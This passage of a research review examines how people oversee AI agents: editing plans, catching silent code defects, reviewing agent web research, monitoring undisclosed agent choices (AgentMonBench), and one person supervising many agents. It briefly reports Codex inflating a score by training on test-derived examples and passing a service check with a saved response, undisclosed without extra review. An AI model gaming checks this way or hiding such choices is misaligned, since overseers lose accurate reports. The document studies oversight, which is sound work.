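The researchers also tested the planner on its own. They took 200 correct plans, broke them in known ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, and gave the planner an instruction describing the repair. They also ran the repaired plans for 50 maths problems, and the table shows how often these gave the right answer.

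| Repair | Global feedback | Targeted feedback | Targeted, with the whole plan as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a subtask's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Change a subtask's agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge two consecutive subtasks | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Add a missing subtask | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Merge two parallel subtasks | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 66% |

Targeted feedback worked about as well as global feedback when the repair stayed inside one node, but it failed badly when the connections between nodes had to change. For example, a planner that sees only the refund screen can reword that subtask, but if it has to add a fraud check, it has no information about which other subtask holds the customer's order history. Letting the planner change the connections at the edge of the selection lowered average accuracy further, to 19%.

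When the planner rewrote the whole plan, it preserved 97–100% of the nodes it was not asked to change, which gives little support to the participants' fear of global replanning. However, the instructions were precise and named the nodes to change. A vague complaint about a large plan might cause more unintended changes.

The comparison also somewhat favored global feedback, since the targeted instructions deliberately left out node numbers. But the gap was even wider on 51 plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had got wrong by itself. With GPT-5.4 simulating the person, global feedback led to a correct answer for 20 of these plans and targeted feedback for one. The plans often had several linked faults, and the simulated person had to find the right region before describing a repair.

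In a third method, the model turned global feedback into a list of individual graph edits, which a person can inspect line by line. However, 21% of the lists contained an invalid operation, and the remaining plans gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

Better planners make fewer of these mistakes. Out of 200 plans, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty ones and 16 that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty ones, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Most faults were mismatched inputs and outputs, which ordinary software could check. The wrong refund rule is a different kind of fault, because the plan containing it is consistent and improving the planner won't reveal the shop's policy.

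### Planning and working in turns

A person who can't judge a plan before it runs may be able to judge it halfway through. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers built around this idea. The user highlights a question in their notes, and a GPT-4o agent proposes plans with steps such as finding papers or comparing methods. The user picks a plan, edits it, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. This joint drafting and editing is called *co-planning*, and carrying out the steps together is called *co-execution*.

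The user can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. After each step, they can correct its output, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. They can also go back and change the plan. If an edit makes later steps no longer make sense, the system replaces them. When a user reruns one step, the agent reruns all the steps after it, including those that didn't depend on the change, because the plan is a list and can't show which steps depend on which.

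Sixteen researchers each did one task from their own projects in Cocoa and another in a chat window with the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. In the plans they completed, the researchers edited 28 of 86 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four.

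Cocoa also changed how people spent their time. With the chat, they spent 54% of the session reading output and 3% asking the agent to revise it. With Cocoa, reading fell to 34%, and working on the outputs rose to 15%. Several people ran one step at a time to avoid running later steps on a bad result. One said that changing an early step at the end "would need to rerun the following steps", which is the rework that the refund graph describes.

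In the lab, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and assigned more steps to themselves, especially developing the main idea and reading important papers closely. Some also wanted to keep steps that replanning had replaced, because their outputs were still useful.

Feng and colleagues measured people's sense of control well, but did not have anyone independent judge the finished work. Their comparison with a chat window also can't separate the benefit of an editable plan from the benefit of moving between planning and execution, because the chat window had no editable plan.

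### When people damage a good plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately, on tasks with known correct answers. They randomly assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan before it ran, another could check and change each action during the run, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone did the same six everyday tasks in a simulation, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the agent. Three of the six starting plans were faulty.

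| Task (starting plan) | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (faulty) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card (faulty) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (faulty) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip (correct) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
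| Average success | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan clearly helped on only one task. In that task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into step 2, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two fixed this. Most people who could edit the plan missed the problem, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

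On the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing significantly lowered the success rate. Average plan quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who could edit only the plan and to 4.8 among those who could do both. Quality also fell on the flight and trip tasks. Editing a correct plan cannot improve it, so the value of plan review depends heavily on how often the first plan is wrong and whether people can tell.

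When He and colleagues analysed involvement during the run, they excluded cases where editing had lowered the plan's quality. This helps to isolate the effect of checking actions, but it raises the average for people who both edited the plan and checked actions to 58%. The full results are more relevant to a company deciding whether to offer plan editing. In those results, people who did both scored only two points higher than people who did neither, which isn't a significant difference. Planning also increased people's mental load and frustration.

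### Trust in plausible plans

Before execution, each person said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted this trust as *calibrated* if the person trusted a highest-quality plan or distrusted a lower-quality one. They expected editing a plan, like debugging a program, to make people more critical.

It didn't, as all four groups averaged 50% or 51%, the score a person would get by trusting all six starting plans. People who couldn't edit the plans came close to doing that. They trusted 81–97% of the correct plans, depending on the task and group, and distrusted only 3–21% of the faulty ones. The researchers suspect that the faulty plans were convincing because, like the correct ones, they had a tidy, numbered structure.

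The measure is flawed because it judges trust by the plan's quality, which can differ from the outcome. The credit card plan was faulty but worked 78% of the time without human involvement, so most people who trusted it were right but still counted as miscalibrated. People who trusted the trip plan counted as well calibrated because the plan was correct, even though the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary without help and failed 94% of the time.

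The currency task avoids this problem, since its plan always failed unless someone edited it. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, only 11–20% distrusted it before the run, while 44–48% distrusted the result afterwards. Seeing what the agent had done helped a good deal, but about half still believed that both transactions had gone through.

The participants were paid to take part online, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the agent used an old model. People with their own money at stake might read more carefully, but other research on automation suggests they might read less carefully with a newer agent whose plans are usually right.

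### Approving plans for teams of robots

For robots, planning errors can have physical consequences. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a system by Hunt and colleagues in which language models discuss a task and agree on a plan, but no robot moves until a human supervisor approves it. If the supervisor finds the plan unreasonable, they explain why and the models discuss it again. In another system, HMCF, people verify the output of the models that coordinate the robots. The survey reports that this check significantly improved success, but gives no figure for it or for the approval step in Hunt's system.

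Robot planners also use dependency graphs. In LiP-LLM, a language model works out which subtasks depend on which, and a mathematical optimiser then assigns them to robots. Li and colleagues warn that if the model's version of the task is plausible but wrong, the optimiser will find the best solution to the wrong problem. For example, if the graph omits that one robot must open a door before another carries a box through it, the optimiser may schedule both subtasks at once. A person who knows the building could spot the missing dependency.

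Software can check some parts of the assignment without the supervisor. In COHERENT, each robot checks whether it can do its subtask, and the central planner revises the assignment if it can't. The supervisor can then concentrate on what the robots should do and in what order. But approving a plan can't prevent errors of perception. In real-world tests of the robot system RoCo, the main obstacle was vision software that misidentified objects, so a robot could follow an approved plan and pick up the wrong thing.

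How a team exchanges information can matter more than any single task assignment. In one simulated box-moving task, robots succeeded 25% of the time when their language models coordinated only among themselves, and 82.5% of the time when a central planner received feedback from local agents. The designers chose these structures in advance, so the result doesn't show whether a supervisor would choose well during a run.

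### What a plan edit can fix

People who can only correct an agent's steps can't add one that the plan left out. In the currency task, the plan was missing a sale, and people who controlled every action but couldn't edit the plan never succeeded. Plan editing raised success to 10–13%. In the trip task, the plan needed no change, and only people who could override the agent's choice of itinerary did noticeably better. This is good evidence that editing the plan and controlling actions fix different errors, though it comes from one task of each kind.

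There is less evidence that errors take less work to fix when caught early. The arrows in the graph imply this, and the experiments on late answers suggest the same for short tasks, but none of these studies planted an error and compared the work needed to fix it in the plan with the work needed to fix it later. They also did not measure whether people divide work between themselves and agents better than an orchestrator would. Magentic-UI, another system with editable plans, has results on human help, but they come from simulated users.

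Agents often fail even with a good plan. In the experiment by He and colleagues, plans with the two lowest grades succeeded only 1.8% of the time, but plans with the highest grade still failed a third of the time. In nearly all of those failures, the agent either gave an action the wrong inputs or failed to produce a valid action.

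## Judging finished work: the person as evaluator

An agent can follow a good plan and still produce faulty work, so somebody usually has to judge the result. At step 8 of the refund run, the developer sees the changed lines and passing tests, and has to decide whether to accept the work.

The value of a developer's review of finished work depends on whether the developer can tell that the work is wrong and whether they notice errors that tests or another language model would miss. A reviewer who finds only a few errors that nothing else would catch may add more than one who finds most errors but only those an automated test would also have found.

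### How silent defects get through

A *silent defect* is an error in finished work that passes the checks the person sees. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted such defects in a coding agent's work and recorded how 36 people reviewed it. Each person did six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' charges or merging class times. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the checks in two, with a comment explaining the problem.

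People had to get a passing result before they could hand in a task, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, they fixed 28, or 39%. The researchers traced how far people got in each case:

| Stage reached | All 71 cases | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
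|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 28 | 10 | 18 |

People relied on the passing check alone in only six cases. In 23 others, they did extra checking that was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that showed the error but didn't realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Two of the 28 fixes were made another way, such as by reading the code directly.

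Working out what to test was therefore the hardest part. Once people had revealing evidence, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. Of the 43 rated solutions that still contained a silent defect, 34 (79%) received a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost one point higher, on average, on the task where they fixed it.

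People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference must be repair time, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. The share of silent defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

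After the first round, people saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. This is encouraging for companies that can tell reviewers what they missed. However, one participant said the feedback had suggested "there might be a trap", and a reviewer at work has less reason to expect one. Half of the programs that passed the checks also contained a silent defect, a far higher share than in most real work.

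### Tests that can reveal the defect

One of the six tasks happens to involve refunds. The program had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version treated a refund like a cancellation, so it left refunds out instead of subtracting them. With amounts of $40, three possible tests give these totals:

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
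|---|---|---|
| One approved charge | $40 | $40 |
| One cancelled charge | $0 | $0 |
| One approved charge and an equal refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test is *diagnostic*, meaning that the correct and faulty programs give different results on it. The test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but both programs would pass it. To design a diagnostic test, a person has to imagine a specific error the program could contain and find an input that would reveal it. CONTRA searches for such inputs before the agent writes any code, to decide which questions to ask.

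This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and nine of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a program that merged overlapping class times. The program also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 10:00 to 11:00 and another from 11:00 to 12:00 became a single two-hour class. To find the defect, a person would have to test two such classes or notice a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than".

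The overall rate of 39% therefore depends as much on the choice of defects as on the people. It might have been near 75% if all six defects had been like the refund error, or below 10% if all six had been like the timetable error. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six tasks, so people had little sense of which tasks were hard.

A diagnostic test for the shop's refund feature is to order two items and return one. The developer could do this in a minute without reading any code. Asking the agent to write more tests would probably not help, because it would base them on the same guess about full refunds.

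### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

In interviews before the experiment, one person said that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and led to more careful checking. The experiment gives some support for this. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came right after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

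The drop is large, but the 9% comes from six people, who also faced a different mix of tasks. The drop remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's difficulty, and they call the result suggestive.

Two other figures in the paper are reasons for more caution. People fixed 39% of the silent defects before the visible failure in a round. If a failure simply made people careful for a while, the rate should have fallen back to about 39% as the effect wore off, and there is no obvious reason for it to fall to 9%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure. That implies 14 fixes out of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the group with the 9% rate, that rate doubles to 18%.

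A failure plausibly makes people check the next piece of work more carefully. How long this lasts is unknown, and the study gives no good reason to think that one correct result ends it.

### Reviewing an answer through the record of the run

A person can run a program to see whether it works, but a reviewer checking an agent's answer to a question it researched on the web has to rely on the answer, the sources and the record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined how well people can review work this way. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

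In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A text summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A *specification* listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family didn't want guest tickets. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own questions, so people may have done better with the specification because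 its questions were easier.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to take a reasonable process as a sign of a correct answer, but an agent can visit the right website, find the price list and still copy the wrong price. Similarly, people in a study by He and colleagues tended to trust plans that looked tidy.

The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full record. Clicking on a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshots. Each reviewer judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

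| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The difference arose because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

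They did catch errors about 40 seconds faster, which would help someone reviewing results from many agents. But with 13 caught errors in each condition, the confidence interval for the time difference includes zero. The interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero.

Confidence probably increased because the new interface put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. The check mark looks like independent confirmation to a reviewer, but it only repeats the agent's record. A better design might show the check mark only when something other than the agent has confirmed that the requirement was met.

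People also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One person asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of six, and decided this was probably good enough. The five recipes would fail against a fixed answer key, although the person who asked for them was satisfied. Others changed the format or content they wanted after seeing a result.

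### Choices the agent never mentioned

People in these studies liked having a list of the agent's assumptions. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, which a company can't do for every run. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can find such choices automatically. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

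- **SpecGAP** removes several rules from a description of a software project but leaves the code that follows them. The model has to find behaviour that the description no longer covers. In the refund run, this would be the restriction to full refunds, which is in the code but not in the developer's request.
- **SilentSwap** changes five documented behaviours in a project's code without making any existing test fail. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might start to accept answers with a similar meaning. The researchers confirmed each change with a diagnostic test of their own.
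- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model sees the session up to that point and has to identify the choice that the user should have had a chance to check.

The researchers also built a tool that organises the evidence before the model reads it. The tool links each piece to its source, groups the pieces into activities, and connects related activities in a graph. For a recorded session, an activity consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. The tool uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it can't invent evidence.

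The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for four of the eight models, first without this tool and then with it. Two other language models graded the answers.

| Model | SpecGAP: finding the missing rules | SilentSwap: understanding the change | FeedbackTrace: identifying the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
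| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

Even at the best scores, many choices go unreported. Long records made the task harder. Without the tool, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third, where people need the most help.

Sun and colleagues also added their tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent had trained a model on examples derived from its test data, which inflated its score. In another, a check of an online service had passed because the program reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed all five problems with the added review and none without it. These were selected cases, so they illustrate what such a review can catch but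 don't show how often it would.

AgentMonBench tests models, and nobody has yet measured whether people make better decisions with the models' reports. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people became more confident in wrong answers when they had a clear list of requirements and assumptions. A report that contains only half of the important choices might similarly make a reviewer less likely to look for the rest.

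### What human reviewers reject after the tests pass

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and measured whether people or models could find it. Researchers have to compare human judgment with automatic tests on the same work to find out what human judgment adds.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice had people judge finished code from open-source projects. In these projects, a developer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the main code. An automatic test can show that the change produces the expected output, but a maintainer also considers whether other people can read, extend and rely on it.

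METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. On average, the agent passed the project developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

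The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, while the original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task across the set. A change that fails review can therefore still save time, though the estimate is rough and excludes the time spent finding the problems.

The larger comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told which changes came from models and which from people.

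The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68, or 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test results. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally unpredictable about human and AI changes. It also depends on a small sample of 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted rate for the model in the example would go from 62% down to 42%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

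Only some of the rejections were about style, though GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models. Maintainers rejected other changes because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a change only had to be at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met it, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested.

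The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human developers normally can. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may already avoid some of them. The evidence that the gap grew over time is weak, because it mostly disappears when METR includes only models that led the field when they were released.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution can fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found valid changes among the failures for only one of 27 issues.

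METR's comparisons are good evidence that tests miss things that matter to maintainers. They don't show that only a person could notice them, because no language model reviewed the same changes. A model could probably catch missing documentation or bad formatting, but it would have more trouble judging whether a feature belongs in the project.

### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no tests to pass, so expert judgment is often the only standard for choosing between proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether language models can match that judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and experienced researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5.

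Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal.

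To estimate how well people agree with these labels, they used scores from the other discussion pair, who had not taken part in the same conversation. For each proposal they picked one of these researchers' scores at random, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. It did in an estimated 77% of cases. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

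The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. With a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question, which may be a reason for the low accuracy.

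Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that they did no better than other models on this test, and both scored near chance. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

The comparison between models and people may also be unfair to both, since either might decide differently with more time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 did very little reasoning.

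### What agreement between experts can establish

Suppose each pair of proposals has one that is really better, and each expert picks it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

In TASTE, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, 68% when they were strongly confident after it, and 77% when the scores also had to differ by two points. Under these assumptions, these rates correspond to experts who are right 62%, 80% and 87% of the time.

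Even a perfect judge would score only 87% on the final test, because about 13% of the labels would be wrong. A model could also exceed the human figure of 77% by judging better than a single expert does.

By this measure, the experts' choices before discussion were only a little better than chance, so a test based on them would have been nearly useless. The final labels, after filtering, are much more reliable, but they cover only the pairs in which somebody was highly confident of a large difference. A good score on those pairs would be weak evidence of good performance on the close decisions that people most want help with.

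This depends on experts making independent mistakes. If they share a bias, such as a preference for methods that are popular in their field, they can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Discussion can have the same effect when one person persuades another of something false, so there is good reason to compare researchers who were not in the same discussion. If there is no single right answer, which In and colleagues argue is the case for labels of faulty steps, agreement only measures how common an opinion is.

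How much this matters depends on what the experts are judging. Maintainers have to look after the code for years, so their approval is part of what makes a change acceptable, even if another maintainer would have decided differently. A researcher's preference for a proposal is closer to a forecast, which the experiment can prove wrong. In the refund run, the developer decides whether the shop gives partial refunds, but someone has to try refunding half an order to find out whether the code can do it.

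## One person and many agents

Suppose the developer of the refund feature, who had only one agent to look after, now has two more working for the shop. The first is writing a report of each day's sales and asks which time zone to use for the start and end of a day. The second is changing the checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions come from an example by Wang and colleagues in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Either would take a minute to answer, but they arrive together while the developer is testing refunds, so at least one agent has to wait.

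A single agent's question is worth asking if the answer improves the result enough to justify interrupting the person. When one person answers questions from several agents, each answer also delays every other agent in the queue.

### How many agents people run at once

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's Codex usage records to measure the most agents each user ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026, ignoring overlaps of less than 30 seconds. About 64% of users with personal accounts and 67% of those with business accounts never ran more than one agent at a time. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% stayed at one agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at their peak.

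A weekly peak shows little about how many agents a person usually runs, since someone who ran five agents once counts the same as someone who did so every day. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent activity on 11 June, so most were far from supervising a team of agents all day. The most active 1% had at least 71 hours of agent activity a day, or about three agents working around the clock.

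OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, so the company treats them as a preview rather than as typical users. Most people outside the company had hardly begun to run agents in parallel. That may have changed since, because weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

### Agents that wait for people

When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that a year later, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. In the same study, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez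 (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

A few agents are enough to reach this limit. Suppose each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the developer's time. With perfect timing, the developer can keep five agents fully occupied, because answering all five takes 15 minutes, the length of one agent's cycle. With ten agents, a round of answers takes 30 minutes. In that time each agent works for 12 minutes, gets attention for 3 and waits for 15, so the extra five agents add no output.

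Waiting isn't always a loss, because an idle agent costs very little and getting urgent work done matters more than keeping every agent busy. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Agents are poor at signalling how urgently they need help. One engineer in the study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Some employees have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. The study counts this as "meta-work", or managing agents instead of doing the task, which grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein argues that agents lack enough information about what the engineer is doing to judge when to interrupt. A sorting agent would need that information too.

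### Review falls behind the code

Supervisors have to check agents' results as well as answer their questions. At Anthropic, software engineers' *commits* (saved sets of code changes) increased fivefold in six months. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, which are 12 hours for marketing staff and 424 hours for engineers and researchers. An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through about 9% of it. Much of that text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so the estimate is better evidence of how much agents write than of how much goes unreviewed.

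There are more direct signs of a backlog. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner study in which one developer's weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another developer described a growing pile of pull requests because agents wrote code faster than people could review it. These are only two people's accounts, but Johnston and colleagues cite broader work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that large gains on individual coding tasks carry over only partly to finished software because later human steps delay it.

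One response is to let agents review other agents. Ferris and Bonilla followed a woman without formal software training who used agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, while she tried out each change and decided what went live. She made a few important decisions herself and left the rest to the agents, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

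However, the automatic checks had faults of their own. Some backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, it would show 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

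The operator learned to test her checks by deliberately recreating a failure and confirming that the check caught it. This takes more of her time, but she can do it once for a check that runs many times. The case covers one person and one system, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether this arrangement produced fewer defects than ordinary review.

### A model of agents that share one person

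Wang and colleagues' model covers the agents' questions to the person but not the review of finished work. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact. The fact may be in the company's records, so the agent can search for it or ask the person. The agent may also have *independent work*, which it can do without the fact. For example, the sales-report agent can design the charts before it learns the time zone.

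Time passes in equal periods, and each period goes as follows:

1. A central controller, which coordinates all the agents, decides whether to send the person any new questions.
2. The person is available with probability *a*. If available, they can answer one waiting question.
3. Each agent searches the records once, does one unit of independent work, or waits. It can work while the person answers its question.
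4. An agent that has found its fact withdraws any question it has waiting.

A task is complete when the agent has both the fact and the finished independent work. The controller tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ *w*ᵢ*C*ᵢ + Σ *c*ᵢ*S*ᵢ + Σ κᵢ*Q*ᵢ + η*H*.

The first term penalizes delay. *C*ᵢ is the number of periods until task *i* is complete, and *w*ᵢ is the penalty per period, which is higher for urgent tasks. The second term is a penalty of *c*ᵢ for each of the agent's *S*ᵢ searches. The third is a penalty of κᵢ for each question the agent sends, because even an unanswered message interrupts the person. The last is a penalty of η for each of the *H* answers the person gives.

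### When to search and when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that the fact is in the records at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ).

If *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. After one failure, the chance that the next search succeeds is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 0.21, and after two it is 0.075 / 0.55, or about 0.14. The agent searches equally well each time, but each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact. The chance that they do falls from 60% to 43% after one failure.

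An agent that has asked its question and has nothing else to do should keep searching while the person is away, as long as

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which is the cost of the answer plus the cost of waiting an average of 1/*a* periods. If an answer and each period of delay cost 1, and the person is available half the time, this amount is 3. If a search costs 0.1, the agent should search again after four failures, when another search is worth about 0.13, but stop after five, when it is worth only about 0.07.

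The agent should wait longer before first asking if the penalty for interrupting the person is higher. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three if it is 8.

An example shows how an agent with independent work can gain by asking sooner. Suppose one search is enough to show whether the records contain the fact, and the chance that they do is 50%. Delay, interruptions and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The expected total costs are then:

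| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No independent work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of independent work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work may as well search before asking a person, but if it has work left, searching would delay that work by one period. The best policy is then to ask instead of searching, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

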